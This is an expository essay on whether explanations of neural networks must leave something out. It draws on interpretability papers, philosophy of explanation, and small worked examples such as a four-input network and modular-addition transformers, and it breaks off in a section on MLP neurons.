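# What Explanations of Neural Networks Leave Out

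## What would a complete explanation of a neural network be?

A neural network is a mathematical function that a computer fits to examples. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph or a code for each word in a sentence. The network multiplies and adds these numbers in a fixed order to produce output numbers that represent an answer. The multipliers are called weights, and they stay the same from one input to the next. The intermediate results, called activations, change with every input, and a neuron is a place in the network where one such result appears. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before. Between layers, the network applies a simple nonlinear operation, often replacing negative numbers with zero, because without it a hundred layers could compute no more than one layer can.

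Engineers choose a neural network's layout, but training sets its weights. The weights start out random. As examples run through the network, a formula called the loss measures how far each output is from the desired one, and the training procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. The network may learn any rule that lowers the loss. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2018) gives the example of an image classifier whose training pictures contain no orange objects except basketballs. The classifier may come to label every orange object a basketball, and it will still score well on new pictures from the same collection.

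A language model is a network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Most current ones are transformers, a layout that dates from 2017. A transformer keeps a running list of numbers for each token, the residual stream, and each layer adds to that list twice. An attention block brings in information from other positions in the text, so that the numbers for "it" can pick up something from the noun "it" refers to. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, made of neurons of the ordinary kind, then works on each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, write the result as a plain sum, leaving out a rescaling step:

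stream after layer *n* = input numbers + (attention output + MLP output), added up over layers 1 to *n*

Because the blocks' outputs are added together, researchers can credit each block with its own contribution. These contributions are not independent, however, since each block computes its output from a stream that earlier blocks have changed.

A researcher who holds a network's weights can read off any activation, change it by hand and run the rest of the network to see what follows. This access doesn't fully explain why the network produces a particular output. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, contrasts language models with ordinary software in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). A video-game character speaks a line because a programmer wrote it in, but when a language model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it uses one word and not another.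 Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the makers of the leading models still admit they don't fully understand them.

Interpretability research tries to explain why a neural network produces its outputs, and mechanistic interpretability is the branch that looks for the reasons inside the network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the usual procedure into three steps: breaking the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposals.

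### Terms

An explanation is a description of how a network produces some behaviour, meant to be easier for a person to understand than the network itself. Its target, which philosophers call the explanandum, is the behaviour it is meant to explain on a stated set of inputs. The remainder is any part of the target or of the network's computation that the explanation does not account for.

A feature is a pattern in a network's internal activity that researchers take to represent one property of the input or output, such as the colour blue. The pattern may involve one neuron or many. To find features, researchers often train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to reconstruct the activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The reconstruction is inexact, so every explanation built on it leaves out some of the network's activity.

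A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that a researcher claims carries out a particular behaviour. Barez and colleagues require only that the parts jointly contribute to the behaviour, while Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, require the smallest set responsible for the task. The stricter definition favours leaving parts out. The basic test of a component's importance is ablation, in which researchers remove its contribution or replace it with a neutral value and see what changes.

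### A network with sixteen cases

Take a network with four yes/no inputs, and write 1 for an input that is on and 0 for one that is off. There are sixteen possible cases. The network answers yes on 1100, 1101, 1110 and 0011, and no on the other twelve. Two neurons are enough to do this:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
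| Neuron B | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Each neuron adds up the weights of the inputs that are on, adds its constant, and turns a negative total into zero. The network adds the two neurons' results and outputs yes if the sum is above zero. On 1101, neuron A gives 2 + 2 − 1 − 2 = 1 and neuron B gives 0, so the output is yes. On 1111, neuron A gives 2 + 2 − 1 − 1 − 2 = 0 and neuron B gives 0, so the output is no.

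Now suppose someone explains the network in one sentence, "It answers yes when the first two inputs are on." This explanation is right on 14 of the 16 cases, though "It always answers no" is right on 12. It fails on 1111, where it predicts yes but the network answers no, and on 0011, where it misses a second route to yes.

*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) cites an earlier experiment by Kulesza and colleagues that separated these two kinds of fault. The experiment varied the soundness ("nothing but the truth") and completeness ("the whole truth") of explanations for a recommendation system, and found that completeness was important for building accurate mental models of the system. In these terms, 1111 is a failure of soundness and 0011 is a failure of completeness. A remainder, as defined above, includes both kinds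 of failure.

Ablation shows that the second route runs through neuron B. Setting B to zero changes the network's answer on 0011 from yes to no and leaves the other fifteen answers unchanged. Neuron A on its own is therefore a circuit that matches the network in fifteen of the sixteen cases. A researcher who found this circuit might caption it "the first two inputs are on", but that caption matches the network in only fourteen. It misses 0011, as the circuit does, and it is also wrong on 1111, because neuron A responds to the last two inputs too and falls to zero when both are on.

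### Four things "complete" can mean

One may want an explanation to cover every input. For the small network, a longer sentence can do this: the output is yes when the first two inputs are on and the last two are not both on, or when the last two are on and the first two are both off. Anyone can check this against all sixteen cases. A language model has too many possible inputs for such a check. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible prompts of just ten tokens, so any claim about every input has to rest on something other than testing them all. Sharkey and colleagues nonetheless include such claims in the field's aims. They define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve practical goals such as controlling it.

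The longer sentence never mentions neurons A and B, and it would also fit a different network that gave the same answers. Completeness over components is a stricter standard. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) calls an interpretation complete when every component of the model has an explanation that a person can understand, and acknowledges that interpretations in practice are partial. That condition alone is easy to meet, since one could correctly label every component "a mathematical function". The paper therefore also requires that each component can be rebuilt from its explanation to within a set tolerance of the original.

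Barez and colleagues use "completeness" more loosely, to mean the share of a behaviour accounted for by the components a researcher has identified. Neuron A scores well by that measure because it accounts for three of the four yes answers. The "ambitious" programme they describe would require more than identifying neuron A, since it aims for a comprehensive account of how a model computes what it does.

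The tolerance in the rebuilding test sets how precise an explanation must be. The small network's sum is 2 on 1100 and 1 on each of the other three yes cases. The longer sentence gets every answer right but leaves out that difference. Whether the omission matters depends on how the sum is used. It doesn't matter if a program only checks that the sum is above zero, but it might if another network takes the sum as its input. The same issue arises on a larger scale in a language model, which outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. An explanation can correctly name the most likely next token and still be well off on the probabilities. Gauderis and colleagues let the user choose both the tolerance and the inputs on which to measure the error.

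It is hard to see how any description could answer every question a person might ask about a network, because people keep thinking of new ones. The table shows why the network answers no to 1111, since the last two inputs pull neuron A down to zero. It doesn't show why training arrived at these weights, because it would look the same whatever procedure had produced them. Lipton separates several of the things people want when they ask for a transparent model. They may want to hold the whole model in mind and step through its calculations, to have an intuitive meaning for each part, or to know that the training procedure will behave well on a new problem. A model can satisfy one of these wishes without satisfying the others.

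### The list of weights

The list of a network's weights, together with the architecture that sets the order of the arithmetic, is a complete description of the network, and anyone who has the network has this description. It covers every input, includes every component and is exact to the last digit.

It is also close to useless to a reader. Even with the ten numbers in the table above, most people would have to work through the sixteen cases to find out what the network does. ResNet, an image classifier, has about 50 million weights and performs about ten billion operations to classify one picture. A person doing one operation a second, without sleep, would need more than three hundred years to work through a single photograph. They would then know which label the network produced, but not what in the photograph led to it.

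The ResNet figures come from Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Explanations*, the standard early statement of the problem. They judge an explanation by its interpretability and its completeness. Interpretability is how well it describes the system's internals in terms a person can understand. Completeness is how accurately it describes the system's operation, and an explanation is more complete when it lets people anticipate the behaviour in more situations. They note that a "perfectly complete explanation" can always be given by listing all the operations and parameters. It is difficult to achieve both at once, because the most accurate descriptions are hard for people to follow and the easiest ones often have little predictive power.

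Gilpin and colleagues argued that designers of explanation methods should let users trade simplicity for detail, and that evaluators should compare methods across the whole range from the most readable description to the most complete. They also thought it "fundamentally unethical" to offer a simplified description to win trust if users cannot understand its limitations.

Their notion of completeness, however, combines several things. An explanation that anticipates behaviour in more situations covers more inputs, while one that reveals every operation and parameter describes more components, and describes them more precisely. The longer sentence about the four-input network is easy to read and gives every yes/no answer correctly, yet it describes none of the network's operations. So the tension they describe does not apply equally to every meaning of "complete", at least in a case this small.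 They also reported the difficulty without proving that it must hold in general, and whether an explanation must always leave something out is a separate question.

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, think that a network's weights can help explain its output even when the explanation is hard to understand. They apply accounts of explanation from the philosophy of science to a medical network that grades the density of breast tissue in mammograms. The network's classification of an image can be deduced from its weights, its layout and the numbers that encode the image. This deduction counts as an explanation on a classic account, which requires a valid deduction from premises that include something law-like. Longer premises make the explanation harder to understand, but it is still an explanation. How well it is understood also depends partly on the person.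 They call the process of turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand "interpretation".

This disagreement is only partly about the word "explanation". The list of weights counts as an explanation if an explanation only has to entail the result, but not if it has to be simpler to grasp than the network. If every network already has a complete explanation, as Erasmus and colleagues hold, the remaining task is to find an understandable counterpart to it, and the omissions arise in that search.

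They sort interpretations by three pairs of terms. One pair is "global" and "local", where an explanation is local relative to another if its target is a subset of the other's. In their example, a network outputs the absolute value of a number, and "the output equals the input" is enough to explain it for positive inputs alone. Similarly, the short sentence about the four-input network, "yes when the first two are on", no longer has any errors when the target includes only the twelve cases in which the last two inputs are not both on.

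"Approximative or isomorphic" describes how closely the new explanation matches the old one. A common technique is to train a decision tree, a branching series of simple tests, to imitate a network's outputs. A small tree gives a rough imitation. Letting the tree grow can make the imitation as close as one likes, but for useful networks the close imitations tend to be very large, which removes much of the gain in understanding. Even an exact counterpart doesn't guarantee understanding, since a person can understand one of two equivalent descriptions but not the other.

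"Total or partial" is the pair most likely to mislead, because the terms describe which parts of an explanation are replaced, not how much it covers. A partial interpretation keeps the target and replaces something else, typically the account given of the target, so it may leave nothing out. A total interpretation changes every part, including the statement of the target, as when someone substitutes "radiologically white tissue" for an unexplained variable *v* throughout.

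The local/global pair thus concerns inputs, the approximative/isomorphic pair mostly concerns precision, and the total/partial pair concerns whether the question has stayed the same. None of them concerns components, and a decision tree can copy a network's outputs perfectly without describing a single neuron. Components are the main concern of mechanistic interpretability, but according to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), the field has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description". Two researchers can therefore study the same weights, agree on every number, and still disagree about whether the components have been explained.

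## Must every explanation leave something out?

A list of a network's weights leaves nothing out, but nobody learns much by reading it. Several authors argue that any description simple enough to be useful must lose something. Some reason from mathematics and others from the philosophy of explanation, and they have different losses in mind.

### A perfect copy would be the model itself

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that explanations "must be wrong." She defines an explanation as a separate model that imitates most of the behaviour of a black box, meaning a model that is either secret or too complicated for anyone to understand. If the explanation matched the black box's computation completely, it would equal the black box, and nobody would need the original. So any explanation worth having alongside the original must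 differ from it somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and a judge who cannot tell which cases it gets wrong has little reason to trust the explanation or the black box.

The argument depends on what "faithful" means. Two different descriptions can give the same answer on every input. If faithfulness means matching the answers, the longer sentence about the four-input network is a perfectly faithful explanation, even though it is not the network. Rudin allows for this case in a parenthesis, saying that the original model would then be interpretable. Her conclusion survives, but only for models whose behaviour has no comprehensible description. The number of weights is not enough to determine whether a model is one of these.

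If faithfulness means matching the computation, the longer sentence fails because it doesn't mention the neurons. Rudin also distinguishes matching a model's computation from matching its predictions. Most models that predict whether someone will be rearrested use age and criminal history but not race. Both are correlated with race in the data she has worked with, so a second model could imitate the predictions fairly well using a rule about race. That rule would give a defendant a false account of how the prediction was calculated. She thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that US courts use. ProPublica fitted a simple model that included race to the scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

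On the stricter reading, an explanation simpler than the network must leave out some of the network's steps, because keeping every step at full precision would only reproduce the network. This makes the explanation incomplete but not necessarily wrong, since it can still describe the remaining steps accurately.

Rudin proposes that we stop using black boxes for serious decisions and build models that people can read directly. She reports that a model with three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, accepts this advice for data in tables, where recent results suggest little loss of accuracy. For other kinds of data, a readable model may predict less accurately and so capture less of the world, which he regards as another way of losing truth.

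### Counting the short descriptions

A simple count shows that most functions have no short exact description. A function of four yes/no inputs must answer yes or no for each of sixteen possible input combinations, so there are 2^16 = 65,536 such functions. Writing out the sixteen answers as ones and zeros describes any of them in 16 bits.

Suppose a reader will accept only descriptions shorter than 10 bits. There is one description of zero bits, two of one bit, four of two bits, and so on up to 512 of nine bits, for a total of 1,023. Each describes at most one function, so at most 1,023 of the 65,536 functions, or 1.6%, can have an exact description that short.

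The result holds for any language fixed in advance, but the choice of language determines which functions get short descriptions. One could design a language in which the digit "1" stands for the four-input network of the previous section. The count therefore applies to the set of functions as a whole and cannot show that any particular function lacks a short description.

Short descriptions can cover many more functions if a few errors are allowed. If a description may be wrong on one case, it also serves for the sixteen functions that differ from its own in a single answer. The 1,023 descriptions then cover at most 17 × 1,023 = 17,391 functions, about 27% of the total. If a description may be wrong on up to two cases, it serves for 1 + 16 + 120 = 137 functions, and 137 × 1,023 = 140,151 is more than twice the total number of functions. It is then possible that every function has a short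 description, but the count doesn't guarantee it, because the groups of 137 overlap.

One method that always saves space is to record the first twelve answers, then add one bit for whichever answer is more common among the last four. This takes 13 bits instead of 16 and gets at most two cases wrong.

Exact descriptions become harder to shorten as the number of inputs grows. A function of twenty yes/no inputs has over a million cases, and fewer than one such function in 500 has an exact description even ten bits shorter than the full list of answers.

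### Rao's theorem

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, measures how complex an individual model is by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the model's output on every input. Switching programming languages changes this length by at most a fixed amount, whatever the model. Rao defines an explanation as a function from inputs to outputs that approximates the model and is simple enough for people to interpret.

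According to Rao's Complexity Gap Theorem, if an explanation's shortest program is shorter than the model's by more than some constant, the two give different outputs on at least one input. If they agreed on every input, they would be the same function, so the explanation's program would also compute the model. The model would then have a program shorter than its own shortest program, which is impossible.

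This is true almost by definition. The theorem compares the explanation with the shortest program, not with the list of weights. A network with a billion weights might compute something that one page of code could compute exactly, and the theorem would then permit a perfect explanation one page long. Rao also proves that a function with a program of a given length has an error-free explanation of the same length. Finding out how much a particular network could shrink would require knowing its Kolmogorov complexity, which no general procedure can compute.

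The theorem also guarantees only one disagreement, which could be a single wrong answer among the 10^47 possible ten-token prompts. Rao nonetheless concludes that no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can interpret and negligible error all at once. To argue this, Rao measures error by the worst case. For a yes-or-no classifier, one mistake on an input that nobody will ever enter makes the worst-case error as large as possible, even if the average error over the inputs people do enter is zero.

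Rao tries to extend the claim to average error, but the extension fails when some inputs never occur, because a shorter function can then match the model on every input that does occur. For example, the short sentence about the four-input network has no error if the last two inputs are never on together.

Rao also states that for almost every random yes/no function, any explanation even modestly shorter than the full list of answers is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. This cannot be right as stated, because the recipe above works for any number of inputs. If we store three quarters of the answers and give the more common answer for the rest, at most an eighth of the answers are wrong. Rao's proof does hold for explanations less than about 18% as long as the full list. So explanations of random functions are hard to shorten drastically, even if the reader accepts many errors, but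 moderate shortening causes fewer errors than Rao claims.

Explaining a model is easier when the explanation has to cover fewer inputs. Rao shows that, for a given length, the best explanation of a model near one input is at least as accurate there as the best explanation for all inputs. If the model's output changes slowly, a single number can approximate it throughout a small enough neighbourhood. Real data may also fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs. In Rao's example, each input consists of 1,000 numbers, but in practice the inputs lie close to a 10-dimensional surface. For slowly changing functions, halving the tolerated error then multiplies the upper limit on the explanation's length by roughly 2^10, about a thousand, instead of 2^1000.

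### Trained networks are not random functions

The counting argument weights every function equally, but training favours some functions over others. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that a network can do well on new examples only if it has picked up regularities from its training data. A regularity permits a shorter description. For example, an equation and a starting position can replace a long table of a pendulum's positions over time. A network trained on random labels may memorise them, but it has no regularity to generalise from. The networks people most want to explain therefore compute functions that are far from typical.

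This is a good answer to the counting argument, but it doesn't quantify how far a trained network can be compressed. A language model also stores facts, such as who was born in which town, and no short formula will generate a long list of birthplaces. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that some networks memorise answers or rely on collections of faulty rules of thumb. Researchers have to study a given network to find out how much of it is pattern and how much is list.

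Even a very short, complete description of a network may not help a reader understand it. Suppose a network learns from examples generated by a small script with a fixed random seed. The script and the training code together determine every weight, provided the computer does the arithmetic the same way each time, so they describe the network completely in perhaps a few pages. Someone who read those pages would know what the network was trained on but would have almost no idea how it arrives at its answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a similar point about a zip file, which is shorter than the original document but no easier to understand.

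This matters for Rao's theorem, because the paper treats Kolmogorov complexity as the least mental effort that understanding a function could take. The training script suggests that a short description can still be very hard to understand, and a long description with worked examples is often easier to follow than a short one without them. Theorems about length limit how short an exact description can be, but they don't settle the related question of what a person can understand.

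### Too many causes to list

Philosophers argued that explanations are partial long before anyone worried about explaining neural networks. Lewis's main thesis in *Causal Explanation* is that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. In his example, an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car all helped to cause a crash. Each of those had causes of its own, and there were intermediate steps between any cause and its effect. The birth of the driver's grandmother is also part of the history, although nobody investigating the crash would mention it.

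Lewis calls the complete truth about such a history "the whole explanation", and thinks it very unlikely that anyone could ever know or convey it. Some questions, such as who committed a murder, have complete answers, but Lewis writes that why-questions are among those that "inevitably get partial answers".

Railton (1981), in *Probability, Explanation, and Information*, describes the complete version in more detail and calls it the ideal explanatory text. For an event with ordinary causes, the text would cover every link in the causal network leading up to it, the mechanisms at work, and the derivation of every law involved, at all levels of description. If time is infinitely divisible, the text is infinite. Everyday explanations convey information about parts of this text. Someone who says that a Geiger counter is clicking because the rock beside it contains uranium identifies a central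 feature of the text but leaves out radioactive decay and the workings of the counter.

Railton thinks scientists want to be able, at least in principle, to produce any part of such a text on request, but don't try to write the whole thing. A phenomenon remains incompletely understood as long as there are parts nobody could supply. So every explanation anyone gives might be partial even if the community's understanding has no gaps.

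Neural networks are an unusual case because their fine detail is easy to obtain, while in physics it is often the hardest part to get. A network turns its input into an output through a finite list of arithmetic steps, and anyone with the weights can print any of them. Nobody investigating a car crash has records like that. But Railton's text covers all levels of description, and researchers mostly cannot produce the higher-level parts, which would describe what groups of those steps accomplish.

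The history behind a model's output is endless if we trace it back past the input. Räz notes that this history includes the training process, the training data, and how each of these came about. He argues that reciting it all would not be an explanation, because nobody could grasp it. But he also says that if someone asks only about the function that produced a prediction, and that function is a formula with a few variables, stating the formula answers the question completely. So explanations inevitably leave something out when they answer open-ended questions about causes, but not when they answer some narrower questions about a model.

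### Omissions that improve an explanation

Lewis held that, other things being equal, an explanation is better the more correct information it gives about the causal history. He recognised that a speaker can overload a listener or dwell on things the listener didn't ask about. But he still counted the grandmother's birth as explanatory information, even though nobody is likely to want it.

Other philosophers think that some of this information does not belong in an explanation. In *Depth* (2008), Michael Strevens argues that an explanation should include only what made a difference to whether the event happened. He starts with a description of the causes that guarantees the event, then makes the description less and less specific as long as it still guarantees the event.

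In the four-input network, neuron A's total is 1 on input 1101, and the network answers yes. An explanation of that answer can omit the exact total, since any positive total would have led to the same answer. It can also omit which of the last two inputs was on. The remaining explanation is that the first two inputs were on and the last two were not both on. Without the condition on the last two inputs, the explanation no longer guarantees a yes, because the network answers no on 1111. By this standard, a good explanation should leave out the total but keep that condition.

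Angela Potochnik goes further in *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017). She defends assumptions that scientists know to be false, arguing that they can help people see a causal pattern that a fully accurate account would obscure. The previous section gave a small example from work on neural networks when it described the residual stream as a plain sum, leaving out a rescaling step. Räz is more wary. He agrees that people usually need idealisations, because even the relevant facts may be too many to take in, but he regards each one as a loss of truth. He also warns that a simplified explanation may mislead non-experts who don't know how it differs from the full one, and that explaining the differences may overload them with the detail it was meant to spare them. He suggests having an expert guide each reader through the differences, which is expensive.

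In *Are More Details Better?* (2020), Carl Craver and David Kaplan argue that only details relevant to the phenomenon make an explanation more complete. They reject the view, which critics had attributed to philosophers who favour mechanistic explanation, that adding detail always improves a model. On their view, an account of a network's answer could be complete without mentioning transistors. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues make a similar point about levels of description in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025). Biologists may treat the firing of a nerve cell as a single step or break it down into the opening and closing of ion channels, and neither description is more real than the other.

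These replies rebut the view that every missing detail is a defect. They don't justify an explanation that leaves out something relevant, such as the second route to yes on 0011. They also rely heavily on the idea of relevance, and what is relevant depends on the question.

### Concepts that people may not have

Even if someone found the right facts about a network and chose well among them, people might not be able to understand some of those facts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the concepts a network uses with those humans have. Some of the network's concepts will be unfamiliar, but people could learn them with effort and a good explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "alien concepts" for those that nobody could translate into human terms. If alien concepts were important to a network's computation, an explanation in human terms would have to leave out some of what mattered most.

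Ayonrinde and Jaburi think mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if there are few such concepts or none, and they turn this condition into a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of any intelligence that contains explanatory knowledge and falls within "some explanatory complexity class". In its weak form, they can understand most of what is important. Ayonrinde and Jaburi model the conjecture on the fact that any universal computer can simulate any other. Perhaps a person with enough time, notes and good tools could similarly understand any mind of the same class. They give no argument for either form, and they leave the complexity class and the meaning of "most" for later work to define.

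The comparison with computers is weakest on the point most important to the conjecture, because simulating something is different from understanding it, as the example of working through ResNet by hand showed. The pessimistic view is no easier to establish, since ten years of failed attempts to translate a concept would show that translating it was difficult, but not that it was impossible. Both forms of the principle also cover only what is "important" for behaviour, so even if the strong form is true, a good explanation may still leave out a great deal that is unimportant for behaviour.

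### Which omissions are unavoidable

The counting argument and Rao's theorem show that an explanation shorter than the shortest exact program must be wrong on at least one input. They imply nothing about the network's components, because they treat the network purely as a table of inputs and outputs. On its stricter reading, Rudin's argument is that an account simpler than the network cannot reproduce every component's computation at full precision, though it may still get every output right.

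For Lewis and Railton, an explanation leaves out most of the history behind an event, but it leaves out less, or nothing, when the question is limited. Alien concepts, if they exist, would limit what human readers in particular can understand, but nobody has shown that they exist. None of this rules out an explanation of a particular network that people can follow and that is exact on a stated set of inputs. Researchers can only find out whether a given network has such an explanation by looking for it.

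## Has any network been explained in full?

Researchers have come closest to a full explanation with very small networks trained on arithmetic. Since 2023, several groups have studied the same few tasks, and later work has repeatedly found something that earlier accounts left out.

### Addition on a clock

In modular addition, numbers start again from zero at a fixed limit, as hours do on a clock. Modulo 113, for example, 100 + 50 is 37. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, so they could test the network on all of them. They trained it on 30% of the sums, and it eventually got nearly all the others right too.

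They found that the network places numbers on a circle and adds them by rotation:

1. It turns the number *a* into cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), the coordinates of a point on a circle. The frequency *w* is 2π*k*/113 for some whole number *k*, so each step from one number to the next is *k*/113 of a full turn.
2. The attention and MLP blocks combine the coordinates of *a* and *b* into cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) and sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)), the point reached by adding the two angles.
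3. For each possible answer *c*, the network computes a score, cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). The right answer scores 1, the maximum, because the angle is then a whole number of turns.

With a single frequency, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, almost as high as the right answer. The network uses five frequencies (*k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the scores. A wrong answer that scores well at one frequency scores badly at others, so the right answer has clearly the highest total.

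Ablation supports this account. Removing any of the five frequencies from the outputs raised the loss significantly, and removing other frequencies did no harm. The network produces 113 scores for each sum, about 1.4 million in total, and a formula with five fitted coefficients accounts for 95% of their variation.

Nanda and colleagues write that they "fully reverse engineer" the algorithm, but their description of the network itself is less complete. For 433 of the 512 neurons in the MLP block, a single frequency explains over 85% of each neuron's variation, but this is not true of the other 79. Replacing the 433 neurons with formulas raised the loss by 3% and had no effect on accuracy.

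Replacing the network's scores with the five-coefficient formula cut the loss to about a fifth of its original value, so the formula is better at modular addition than the network it describes. This is good evidence that the network adds by rotation, but it also means that the network does something else that makes its scores slightly worse. That extra part hardly matters if the goal is to explain the network's answers, but as an explanation of its exact scores, the formula leaves 5% unexplained.

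The remainder would have been larger earlier in training. For about 1,400 passes through the training data, the network only memorised answers. It developed the rotation method over the next 8,000 passes, and only then discarded most of what it had memorised. Halfway through training the network was using both methods, so someone who discovered the circle at that point would have found only one of them.

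### A different algorithm for the same task

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that some use a different method, which they call the Pizza. The rotation method, which they call the Clock, has to multiply coordinates together, and attention makes this possible. In some networks they fixed the attention so that it gave both numbers equal weight, whatever they were, and those networks learned the Pizza.

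The Pizza method averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 5 lies on the line from the centre to 3, and so does the midpoint between 2 and 4. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can work out the sum from the line. The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the sums differ. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but the Pizza's scores are weak for pairs that nearly are, because its formula is the Clock's formula multiplied by |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)|, which is close to zero for those pairs.

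Zhong and colleagues could use this to distinguish the methods, because the Clock's score for the right answer shouldn't depend on the difference between the two numbers. They also isolated single circles in a network with fixed attention, where the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula about 75%.

Zhong and colleagues could move networks from one method to the other by gradually changing how much of the attention was learned and how much was fixed. More learned attention favoured the Clock, and wider networks needed more of it before they switched. But many networks used neither method in a recognisable form. Only 34% of the one-layer networks arranged numbers in clean circles, compared with 6% to 12% of networks with two, three or four layers. The others arranged numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left most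 of the analysis of these to future work.

An explanation of one network that adds modulo 59 may be wrong for another that gives all the same answers. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single abstract algorithm behind the different methods such networks use, but a description general enough to fit them all would have to leave out how they differ.

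### Turning an explanation into a proof

Ablation tests an explanation on the inputs a researcher tries. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, wanted a guarantee that covers every input without running the network on all of them. Their method has three steps:

1. Use the explanation to write a program that takes a network's weights and returns a number.
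2. Prove mathematically that, for any network of the same design, this number is never higher than the network's true accuracy.
3. Run the program on the actual weights. The result is a guaranteed minimum accuracy, or bound.

The program has to use the worst case for any part of the network that the explanation doesn't cover. A good explanation should therefore give a bound close to the true accuracy with little computation. Both conditions are necessary. A program that always returns zero gives a valid bound with almost no computation, but that bound is useless. Running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy without requiring an understanding of how the network works.

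Gross and colleagues tried to fully explain networks that read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each network had one layer, with a single attention head and no MLP block. They trained 151 of them from different random starting weights. Their short explanation is that the head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies whatever it attends to.

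There are 64^4, or nearly 17 million, possible inputs. The table gives average results for three of the 102 proof strategies they tried.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | 2^47 (about 140 trillion) |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 2^25 (about 34 million) |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2^21 (about 2 million) |

The cubic proof uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average, so if the network is right on certain simple sequences, with at most three different numbers in each, it must also be right on the more varied sequences that combine them. The number of cases to check then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. This proof takes about four million times less computation than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower.

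The sub-cubic proof uses more of the explanation. Attention rises with the size of a number in much the same way whatever the last number is, so the program can treat many small numbers as a group and assume the worst case for them. This proof takes a sixteenth as much computation as the cubic proof but guarantees only 70% accuracy. Without one algebraic trick for combining the worst cases, the guarantee drops to 35%.

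They also estimated how much each proof leaves unexplained by counting the numbers someone would still need to measure to describe the network's behaviour fully. Brute force leaves about a billion, one for each of the 64 scores on each input. The cubic proof leaves about 16,000, and the sub-cubic one about 8,000.

### Structureless noise

Part of the gap between 70% and 99.9% comes from what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. The head's attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, which are tables of numbers derived from the weights. The explanation describes the strongest pattern in the product, which gives larger numbers higher scores and is about 620 times stronger than the next. When Gross and colleagues removed this and other simple patterns, they were left with a table of small values with no visible structure.

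In the network they studied most closely, this leftover table always changes the difference between two numbers' scores by less than 1.85. The scores of neighbouring numbers differ by about 7, so the leftover can't normally change which of them gets more attention. But calculating the 1.85 limit requires multiplying out the matrices, the computationally heavy step that a short proof is meant to avoid.

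A method that takes less computation is to measure the leftover part of each matrix separately and assume that the four combine in the worst possible way. This gives a limit of 43, enough to reverse the order of two numbers six apart. An intermediate method, which still needs the leftover matrices multiplied together, gives 10.7. The network works in practice, but the proof has to allow for errors more than twenty times larger than the real ones.

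A deeper network would have more places for these worst cases to build up. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why small errors don't accumulate. If they are right, a network can have an unexplained part that is harmless, even though nobody can easily prove it. They suggest settling for estimates of what typically happens instead of guarantees about the worst case.

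This also makes a loose bound hard to interpret. A bound of 70% could mean that the explanation misses something important, or only that the worst-case arithmetic is crude. Gross and colleagues did find that, at a given proof length, networks that fitted the explanation more closely tended to get tighter bounds. Their experiments were very small, though. The networks had no MLP block, and the sequences were only four numbers long because brute force took too much computation on longer ones.

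### What the neurons were doing

The accounts of modular addition also had a gap, in the MLP block. Nanda and colleagues described the block's inputs and outputs, but not how its neurons turn one into the other. Zhong and colleagues checked what the MLP does in a Pizza network by running it on every possible input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that this check treats the MLP as a black box and doesn't explain how it works.

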